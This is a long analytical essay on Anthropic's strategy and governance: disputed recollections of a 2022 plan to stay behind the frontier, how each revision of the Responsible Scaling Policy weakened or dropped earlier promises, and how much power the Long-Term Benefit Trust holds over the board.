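Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller account in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a long discussion on LessWrong. He had talked with Amodei at length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT came out. He came away thinking that Anthropic would spend heavily on scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to its second-best models and wait for someone else to move first, so that it could stay relevant without intensifying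 the race. The first two generations of Claude seemed to him to follow this plan, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

Both men were describing private conversations from memory. The only similar testimony from before the dispute is a comment on the March 2023 essay. The commenter had recently heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front but "not at the actual front." The employee's reason, like Gwern's, was that good research needed strong models but leading would speed up the race.

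Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, remembered it differently. He wrote that when he was trying to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that Anthropic would avoid advancing the state of the art. He described the strategy then as a "more amorphous" one of thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He added that by 2024 the Responsible Scaling Policy had made the strategy more explicit, and Anthropic would scale and deploy within the policy's limits.

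Nobody in the discussion produced a written promise, and the critics admitted they knew of none. They relied on hints, such as Amodei's remarks to the Future of Life Institute and on the Dwarkesh Podcast. One reader replied that the actual statements were closer to "stay on the frontier" than to staying behind it. The scaling policy does not settle the matter either. It ties the pace of scaling to the readiness of safeguards, and a critic who had assumed Anthropic would stay behind the frontier had read it without noticing any conflict.

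Anthropic may have told investors something different. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up." Some readers thought that Amodei could not honestly have told investors this and Moskovitz the opposite. Gwern saw no contradiction, because a company can train the best model without selling it. If two leading companies each have an unreleased improvement, a newcomer could spend $10 billion to catch up and never earn it back, because the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing their improvements. His critics replied that investors would be unlikely to give billions to a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main rival.

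Whether Claude 3 broke the supposed rule depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, scored higher on every test where readers could find results for both, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported better scores for it. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher on one reader's set of 267 word puzzles, by 31.0 to 27.3. Opus looked stronger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a GPT-4 Turbo score for that test. Perrigo called Claude 3 the most capable public system of its time "by some measures." Claude 3 was a small advance at most. One critic argued that Anthropic had misled people about the model if it was not ahead, and about its intentions if it was.

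*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, defended the release. A commenter objected that it had missed the main complaint, which was about honesty. That complaint is more serious, and the evidence for it is mixed. Two people who had talked to Amodei came away with much the same idea of Anthropic's strategy, and an employee repeated it in early 2023, so the company very probably did have that strategy in 2022. The evidence that Amodei promised to keep to it is weaker, because it consists of what listeners inferred. One participant suggested that the company changed its mind around the time of ChatGPT. If it did, it never announced the change, and it may have gained recruits and money from people who thought the old strategy still held.

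In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic tries "not to make too many promises" and to keep those it makes. He also said that its stated goal was to stay on the frontier.

### How much a delay shows

The best-known argument for taking the delay seriously is in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions where the sender loses something if it backs down. A company that gives something up is more believable than one that only expresses concern. The paper argues that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by holding Claude back and accepting the loss of revenue. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Gwern recalled that Sam Altman used the paper's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic as grounds for trying to remove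 her.

The delay fits the definition of a costly signal rather badly. Anthropic had announced nothing in the summer of 2022, so it would have faced no penalty for changing its mind, and the public learned of its restraint only when it was ending. *Decoding Intentions* classes the lost revenue as an installment cost, which the sender cannot later offset. But the delay also earned Anthropic a reputation for caution, which probably offset part of the loss.

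Anthropic was a young company with no product when it passed up an obvious chance to make money by delaying Claude, which is some evidence that it took safety seriously. But a company with an unfinished product or too few servers would have behaved in much the same way. Outsiders could not test Claude in the summer of 2022, so they could not tell how good it was, how dangerous it might have been or how close it was to being ready. They have to rely mainly on Amodei for the motive, though his explanations have been fairly consistent.

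Amodei has also explained why the delay happened only once. He compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. A company that holds back alone leaves the market to a rival. In 2026 he called the situation of 2022 a "one-time overhang" because Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were, while the public could not until ChatGPT was released. Anthropic's next formal restraint, the pause commitment of 2023, depended on whether its safeguards were ready, not on what rivals had released. Waiting for a competitor to release first would mean little for a lab founded today, but a lab can still decline to sell anything, as Safe Superintelligence does by planning no intermediate products.

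Anthropic's strongest later case of restricted release came on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and he thought the restriction sounded necessary. Outsiders had far more evidence to assess than in 2022. Anthropic named the danger and published a 244-page report on the model, as *The Deferral Trap* notes, and its partners, who included Apple, Google and Microsoft according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview*, could try the model themselves. But the purpose was different, because Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix their software and made no attempt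 to hide from competitors what its model could do. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* dates the first public release of a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Fable has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic continued to reserve the less restricted Mythos versions for vetted organizations.

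## The Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

When Dario Amodei held Claude back in 2022, Anthropic had no written rule about when to do so. About a year later it published one for future models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was specific enough for outsiders to check parts of it, unlike the 2022 delay. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. That version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

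### What Anthropic promised in version 1.0

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The devastation could come from people misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or from a model copying itself and acting in ways nobody intended.

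The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous their capabilities are. Each level requires the safeguards of the level below and adds more. Anthropic based the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Capability | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
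| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests; published descriptions of new models |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone | Security against criminals and other non-state attackers; expert testing that finds no serious route to catastrophic misuse |
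| ASL-4 | Not yet defined; Anthropic's guess included models that could survive in the real world or greatly speed up AI research | Not yet written |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint within a year or two.

A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability, or if someone could bring out that ability for less than 1 percent of what the model had cost to train. A thief could probably undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests for less than that, so such training did not keep a model at ASL-2. The threshold for self-copying was success on half of a list of test tasks.

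Some ASL-3 safeguards had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model. Non-state attackers had to be unlikely to succeed in stealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the theft had to be expensive even for governments. Other safeguards had to be in place before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. World-class experts would spend many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get useful help from it, and they had to fail. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed that the model had to pass these tests, not just undergo them. Anthropic also promised to monitor automatically for misuse and to keep records of the model's use for at least 30 days.

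The scheme depended on a commitment to pause. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its "scaling ability outstrips" its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

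Anthropic did not accept ordinary competition as an excuse for a dangerous model. When it measured how much danger a model added, it would not include other companies' dangerous models in the baseline. It wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

### An imagined model under version 1.0

Anthropic promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in methods, so doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the method raises it fourfold. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements made to a model after its main training.

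Nobody knows in advance how much effective compute makes a model dangerous enough for ASL-3, so Anthropic aimed to make its tests give a warning at about a sixth of that level. For example, if the last model it tested had an effective compute of 1 unit and the dangerous level were 30 units, the tests should give a warning when the successor in training reaches about 5 units.

The successor shows no warning signs at 4 units. Anthropic continues training to 16 units, tests again and gets a warning. The model is well past the warning point of 5 units but only about halfway to the danger point of 30. In the worst case, one test would come just before the warning point and the next at almost four times that level, or just under 20 units, which is still a factor of 1.5 short of the danger point. For this reason Anthropic made the safety margin larger than the gap between tests.

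If the ASL-3 security is ready and Anthropic has written its definition of ASL-4, training can continue. Otherwise Anthropic pauses training and checks whether the warning was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic writes better tests, has the board approve them and resumes training. If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until both requirements are met. If the security takes five more months, training stays paused for those five months, and customers keep using the older models.

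The margin could also be wrong. If it was really threefold, the danger began at 15 units, which the model has already passed. Anthropic would then lock away the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them.

The procedure covers release as well as training. A finished model cannot be released until outside experts have tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

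By Anthropic's account, no AI company had published anything as concrete as the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy still left the main judgments to Anthropic, including whether a warning was a false alarm, and outsiders would have had to rely on whatever test results the company chose to release.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) removed many of the numerical rules. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It dropped the sixfold margin and admitted that the science of testing was too immature to say how large a margin should be. It also replaced the 1 percent rule with the aim of matching the effort it expected from real attackers.

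Anthropic also decided that a model did not need ASL-3 safeguards just because it showed an early ability to copy itself. It replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that reached the checkpoint would get more tests but no automatic increase in safeguards. A new threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic defined the speed-up as two years of normal growth in effective compute within one year, or roughly 1,000-fold, based on normal growth of about 35-fold a year.

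In the introduction, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The rule on pausing was narrower and applied when one model already needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not have and another, still in training, was becoming just as capable. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." Anthropic could keep the imagined model at 16 units by moving its weights to an isolated network, but could not train anything equally capable until the full security was ready. If no such stopgap worked, which Anthropic thought unlikely, it would delete the weights. Version 1.0 had only required it to consider deletion.

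A footnote in version 2.0 mattered more than any of this. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. A year earlier, it had rejected almost exactly this argument for lowering safeguards. Anthropic added this exception for competition sixteen months before it removed the pause commitment.

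In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead review the whole list of thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. It also added two thresholds above those that required ASL-3, one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

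But Anthropic never wrote out the ASL-4 safeguards themselves, though it had said in its 2023 announcement that it was committed to doing so before it reached ASL-3. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it said little more than that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, and promised details in a future update. In the next update, it abandoned the approach.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed only the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic no longer had to protect a model's weights against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that many would-be attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by obtaining a stolen copy. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons. The timing was awkward,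 though, because Anthropic eased the standard eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which it did as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4.

Even so, the ASL-3 safeguards are the policy's best result. Anthropic described them in 2023, when no model needed them, and had them working twenty months later, within the year or two it had predicted.

### Version 3 and the end of the pause commitment

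Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and dropped the general promise it had made 29 months earlier to stop when safeguards fell behind. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from April, explains why. The earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, but the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

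Anthropic split the policy into measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Security against hostile governments illustrates the difference. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to have at least ASL-4 security before it trained or deployed a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3 lists protection of about that strength in the industry column, at roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. In its own column, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, complete records of its internal AI development, and regular checks of Claude's behavior. It expects to lead the industry in such practices but gives no guarantee about how safe AI this advanced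 would be.

The less extreme danger is that a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For this danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard too. The split matters most for the most dangerous models.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay, but they cover only what it calls highly capable models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

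- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It wrote that "we will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this," for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their safety or delay until it can.
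- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out a close race against at least one careless rival, the case people worry about most. Amodei has said American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. And a single competitor with poor safeguards, in any country, cancels the promise to match the others.

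In version 3.1 Anthropic added that even outside these cases "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This commits Anthropic only to considering a pause, whereas the 2023 wording required it to stop under a stated condition. If the imagined model set off a warning at 16 units today, the test result alone would require Anthropic only to take it into account.

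Anthropic did take on new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can normally approve this explanation themselves, but if it relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, followed by a list of ways the case might be wrong. This is an improvement on a bare statement that a model meets ASL-2, because a critic can challenge a particular claim.

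The other new document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says "are not hard commitments." One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

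Versions 3.2 and 3.3 made smaller changes, including giving the trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.4 changed the threshold for automated AI research, which also decides when the remaining promises to delay apply. In version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if AI plausibly doubled the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without it. Since version 3.4, the rate also has to be double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Suppose progress without AI would now be 4 points a year on some scale, the best earlier pace was 6 and the actual pace is 9. That would cross the threshold under version 3.1, because 9 is more than twice 4, but not under version 3.4, which would require a pace of 12. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not progress that only keeps up its old speed with AI's help. That makes sense, but it also means that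 AI can do a great deal of the research before the strictest rules apply.

### What became of each promise

| Promise in version 1.0 | What happened | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test after every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months | Six months from version 2.0; no fixed compute interval in version 3 | Dropped; Risk Reports every three to six months instead |
| Keep a sixfold safety margin | Removed in version 2.0 | Dropped |
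| Apply ASL-3 safeguards when models need them | Requirements changed in versions 2.0 and 2.2; in use since May 2025 | Kept in changed form |
| Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Some thresholds defined in version 2.1; safeguards never written out | Partly missed, then dropped |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Narrowed in version 2.0; general promise removed in version 3.0 | Dropped, apart from the conditional promises |
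| Accept no excuse from rivals' dangerous models | Exception added in version 2.0; rivals central to the reasoning in version 3.0 | Reversed |
| Let staff report violations anonymously | Protection from retaliation added later | Kept and strengthened |
| Change the policy only through the board, after consulting the trust, and publish changes | Same procedure throughout | Kept |

Most of the promises that lasted concern procedure. Anthropic dropped or weakened the ones that would have slowed it in a race, with ASL-3 as the main exception.

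Even the definition of a catastrophe is vaguer now. Anthropic no longer gives a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage and instead refers to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence.

### Whether the promise was ever binding

Anthropic's reason for ending the pause commitment is the same one it gives for its own existence. If careful developers have to stay near the frontier, a long pause by Anthropic alone could leave the world worse off. This argument assumes that rivals would carry on regardless and that Anthropic would quickly lose its influence if it fell behind. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but Anthropic gives little evidence for them in the policy.

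Critics answer that a promise dropped under competition was never binding. A company without competitors loses little by waiting, so a promise to pause matters only when a competitor is ready to take the lead. Anthropic had already considered the danger of a race to the bottom in 2023 and written a rule against it. Andrew Strait's warning in 2024 that the profit motive could override voluntary commitments now looks well founded, even if Anthropic was worried about safety and not money.

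Anthropic also gave up the promise before anyone had tested it, because it expected a situation in which one developer pauses while less careful ones press on. It acknowledged in version 3 that this situation "has not yet arisen."

Defenders can point out that Anthropic did this openly. It followed its own procedure and published each version, usually with a marked-up copy, so anyone can trace the changes. In 2023 it had called the commitments its current best guess. If its leaders no longer believed they would pause alone, leaving the promise in place would have misled employees, customers and governments, who are better served by a conditional promise that the company means to keep.

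This is a better defense of Anthropic's honesty in 2026 than of the original wording. In 2023 the company told readers to expect mostly small changes and gave only one reason for loosening the policy substantially, an extreme emergency. Someone who joined or trusted Anthropic because of the pause commitment had good reason to think the commitment would outlast ordinary competition. But a careful reader could also have seen that the board could remove it at any time, without a notice period or outside consent. The critics are right that nothing outside the company held Anthropic to its word, but the promise did give staff a deadline for building the ASL-3 safeguards. In version 3, Anthropic describes this kind of pressure as a past success of the policy.

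### A delay without a promise

Nine months after ending the pause commitment, Anthropic announced a delay anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the field had to slow down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety progress was too slow. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

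Amodei said that no incident had forced the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more powerful model to develop the next one, though Anthropic itself would try 14 days.

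Defenders see the six-week delay as evidence that Anthropic's restraint never depended on the promise. It is fairly good evidence, because six weeks is meaningful when competitors are only months apart. But Anthropic can end such a delay whenever it likes, judging by a standard it sets for itself. Investors did not seem to regard the delay as a sacrifice, at least on the first day, when Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher. The delay also came amid heavy criticism. By Nolan's account, several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

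That criticism bears directly on the policy. METR, the successor to the organization that helped Anthropic write version 1.0, estimated that autumn that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI itself explained much of the speedup. This resembles the policy's threshold for automated AI research but does not show that Anthropic has crossed it, because the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole and uses an older baseline. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its stock-market listing. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that the policy still has some practical effect.

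Amodei's essay also proposes a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. This is roughly the pause commitment of 2023, applied to every company. The proposal fits Anthropic's view that the problem with the commitment was that only Anthropic had made it.

### The policy as an item on the yardstick

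When labs are compared at the same age, the policy counts for less than it seemed to in 2023, almost entirely because the pause commitment counts for less. Despite the later revisions, Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a detailed safety framework 32 months after its incorporation. The framework defined dangers, set a testing schedule and described safeguards for models that did not yet exist. The credit doesn't depend on Anthropic's motive, since anyone can read the document and see how specific it is.

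The pause commitment lasted less than two and a half years, and Anthropic never disclosed a pause caused by it. It had looked like the strongest part of the early record because it was the only part in which Anthropic agreed in advance to give something up. A later lab without such a promise therefore lacks something that was quite weak in Anthropic's case, and a lab that makes one at the same age should not get much credit until it has kept the promise when doing so meant giving something up.

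Version 1.0 is the right standard for a lab about as old as Anthropic was when it published that version in 2023. But a founder who copied version 3.4 today would be following Anthropic's current practice while promising less than Anthropic did in 2023. It would be unfair to criticize the founder for that without also criticizing Anthropic.

This history suggests two better questions to ask about any lab's safety framework. The first is who can change it, and whether they need the consent of anyone outside the company. Anthropic does poorly on this question. The second is whether the lab built the safeguards it described before its models needed them. Anthropic does fairly well here, although it could not have shown this at 32 months, when ASL-3 was still a plan.

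## The Long-Term Benefit Trust from design to stock-market listing

Anthropic's board can rewrite the scaling policy, so how firmly the policy holds depends on who the directors are. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who would serve on the board.

In September 2023, Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, a deal's effects on people who took no part in it. The general public can't bargain with a company as customers and suppliers can, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public enormously. Its directors did not answer to the public even though it was a public benefit corporation, so it created the trust as a stockholder with no money at stake. Anthropic intended the trust for extreme situations and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary business. In an extreme situation, the trust could give the company's leaders a reason to check a model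 carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

### The design on paper

Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock and gave all of it to the trust. The shares were worth very little money, as Morley and colleagues noted, but they carried the right to elect and remove directors. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority. It would gain the third seat eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or on 24 May 2027, whichever came first. Anthropic phased in this power because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design.

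Five trustees vote the Class T shares. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action
- Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organization
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center

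After that, the trustees would choose their own successors, but had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so that the others regularly reconsider the appointment.

Most trusts benefit particular people, such as someone's grandchildren, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, and its goal is the same as Anthropic's. Someone else must therefore be able to hold the trustees to that goal, and the trust agreement, which is private, gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough.

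The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give them five days' notice before it sold or transferred stock with at least half of the total voting power. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but Anthropic can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees can object to a plan, but only the directors can stop it.

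Anthropic included three ways to change the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the supermajority rule a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would increase as the trust became more powerful. It did not say how large the supermajority had to be.

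### Stein-Perlman's argument that the trust might be powerless

That omission was the main subject of AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in 2024, before Anthropic announced that the trust had elected anyone. He argued that if stockholders could remove the trust's powers, outsiders needed to know how hard that was. A few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to do it. They might not have to, because trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid upsetting the stockholders. Stein-Perlman also took Anthropic's silence as evidence, reasoning that publishing the required percentage would do the company almost no harm unless the percentage was embarrassing. He said his objection was to the secrecy, and he did not claim that the trust should have unlimited power.

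One commenter replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement, since a US president's veto is a real power even though Congress can override it. This commenter would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance with a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5 percent. Another thought readers should put the chance that the trust was powerless at 10 percent or more.

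Both sides of the argument cited OpenAI. Its board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. One side concluded that formal power means little if the people who carry out decisions refuse to accept them. The other thought the board's power was real, because the dismissal might have succeeded under slightly different circumstances.

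Another commenter suggested that the trust's terms might be strong, and that Anthropic kept them secret because it worried investors would fear a crisis like OpenAI's. Stein-Perlman was not convinced, since Anthropic sometimes boasted about how independent the trust was. His inference from the secrecy was the weakest part of his case, because companies keep contracts private for many reasons. His point about the trustees' incentives was stronger, and it holds for any percentages that the stockholders can realistically reach.

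### The thresholds in the certificate

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman got the company's certificate from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds for changing the trust's rights in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change either in separate votes by group or in one combined vote. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board.

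| Kind of vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes, all of which must pass | More than 50% of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | At least 75% of all votes | At least 85% of all votes |

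Anthropic sold Series A stock in its first funding round, and preferred stock is the kind investors in private companies usually buy. The combined vote excluded Class T shares and nonvoting stock. At least 75 percent of the directors also had to approve any change to this part of the certificate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the founders had 40 of the stockholders' 100 votes, the Series A investors 10, the other investors 30, and employees and everyone else 20. Before November 2025, changing the trust's rights would have required separate majorities of the first three groups, or 21, 6 and 16 votes, and the employees' votes would not have mattered. Those majorities add up to 43 votes, so people with less than half of the voting power could have changed the trust's rights. The commenter who thought a simple majority could not override the trust was therefore too optimistic about the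 first two years.

From November 2025, passing separate votes would have taken 30, 5 and 23 votes, or 58 in total, and passing a combined vote would have taken 85. The founders could block a change at either date, because separate votes could not pass without them and everyone else together had only 60 votes, too few for a combined one. The founders also needed the investors to pass a change, since the founders' 40 votes were never enough by themselves.

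The requirement that 75 percent of directors approve a change protected the trust better, once the trust had elected some of them. On a board of five, that means four directors. If the trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have had to vote to weaken it. In September 2023 the trust had elected nobody, so the board could have approved a change without a vote from any director the trust had chosen.

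Stein-Perlman said it was a small point in the trust's favor that the certificate contained nothing bad. He later came to think the thresholds were reasonable. An outsider also told him that stockholders' right to enforce a trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He still could not see the trust agreement, which might contain other ways to weaken the trust. Morley and colleagues had written that the agreement and the certificate used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for major changes, which suggests the same stockholder thresholds applied to both. But this was a summary by Anthropic's own lawyers, and outsiders could not check it.

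The certificate was also hard to interpret. Stein-Perlman noticed a clause that seemed to prevent Anthropic from ever disempowering the trust without the trust's consent, but he suspected he had misunderstood it. Two years later, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, read a newer version and found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T stock to ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. The voting agreement between the trust and other stockholders was also unpublished, and loops thought it might limit which directors the trust could choose.

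Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, called the trust opaque and criticized Anthropic for courting stock-market investors without having disclosed the trust's terms. More than two years earlier, Stein-Perlman had asked for the documents that set out those terms.

### The trust's record in electing directors

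The trust got its rights well before the final deadline of May 2027 because Anthropic raised money so quickly. Anthropic had planned for the trust to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, until May 2024.

| Date | Event | Months from incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Announcement of Kreps's election | 39–40 |
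| July 2024 | Right to elect two of five directors | 41–42 |
| November 2024 | Right to elect three of five directors | 45–46 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins the board | 51–52 |
| February 2026 | Right to elect four of seven directors; Chris Liddell, a former White House official and chief financial officer of Microsoft, joins | 60–61 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins | 63 |
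| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 63–64 |

The trust could elect a majority from November 2024, but its directors did not form one until Narasimhan joined 17 months later. They then held four seats, and the other three belonged to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, whom the investors had elected. The majority ended less than seven weeks later when Kreps left, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. In late October the board still had an empty seat, according to Ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the certificate in force that month, the chief executive could break a tie.

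A delay of a few months in finding a good director is easy to excuse, and the trust may have preferred to choose slowly. But its whole purpose is to put people on the board, and it lacked a majority there for most of the time that it could have had one.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in version 3 of its scaling policy, which took effect in February 2026. By then, the trust had had the right to elect a majority of the board for 15 months, and the board had to consult the trust before changing the policy. Many people would have expected the trust to protect this kind of promise. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed that the commitment no longer made sense or disagreed and chose not to fight over it.

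### Turnover among the trustees

Of the five original trustees, only Shah remained by the listing. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and by the middle of 2024 the trust had replaced neither. Only three trustees were left when Anthropic announced Kreps's election.

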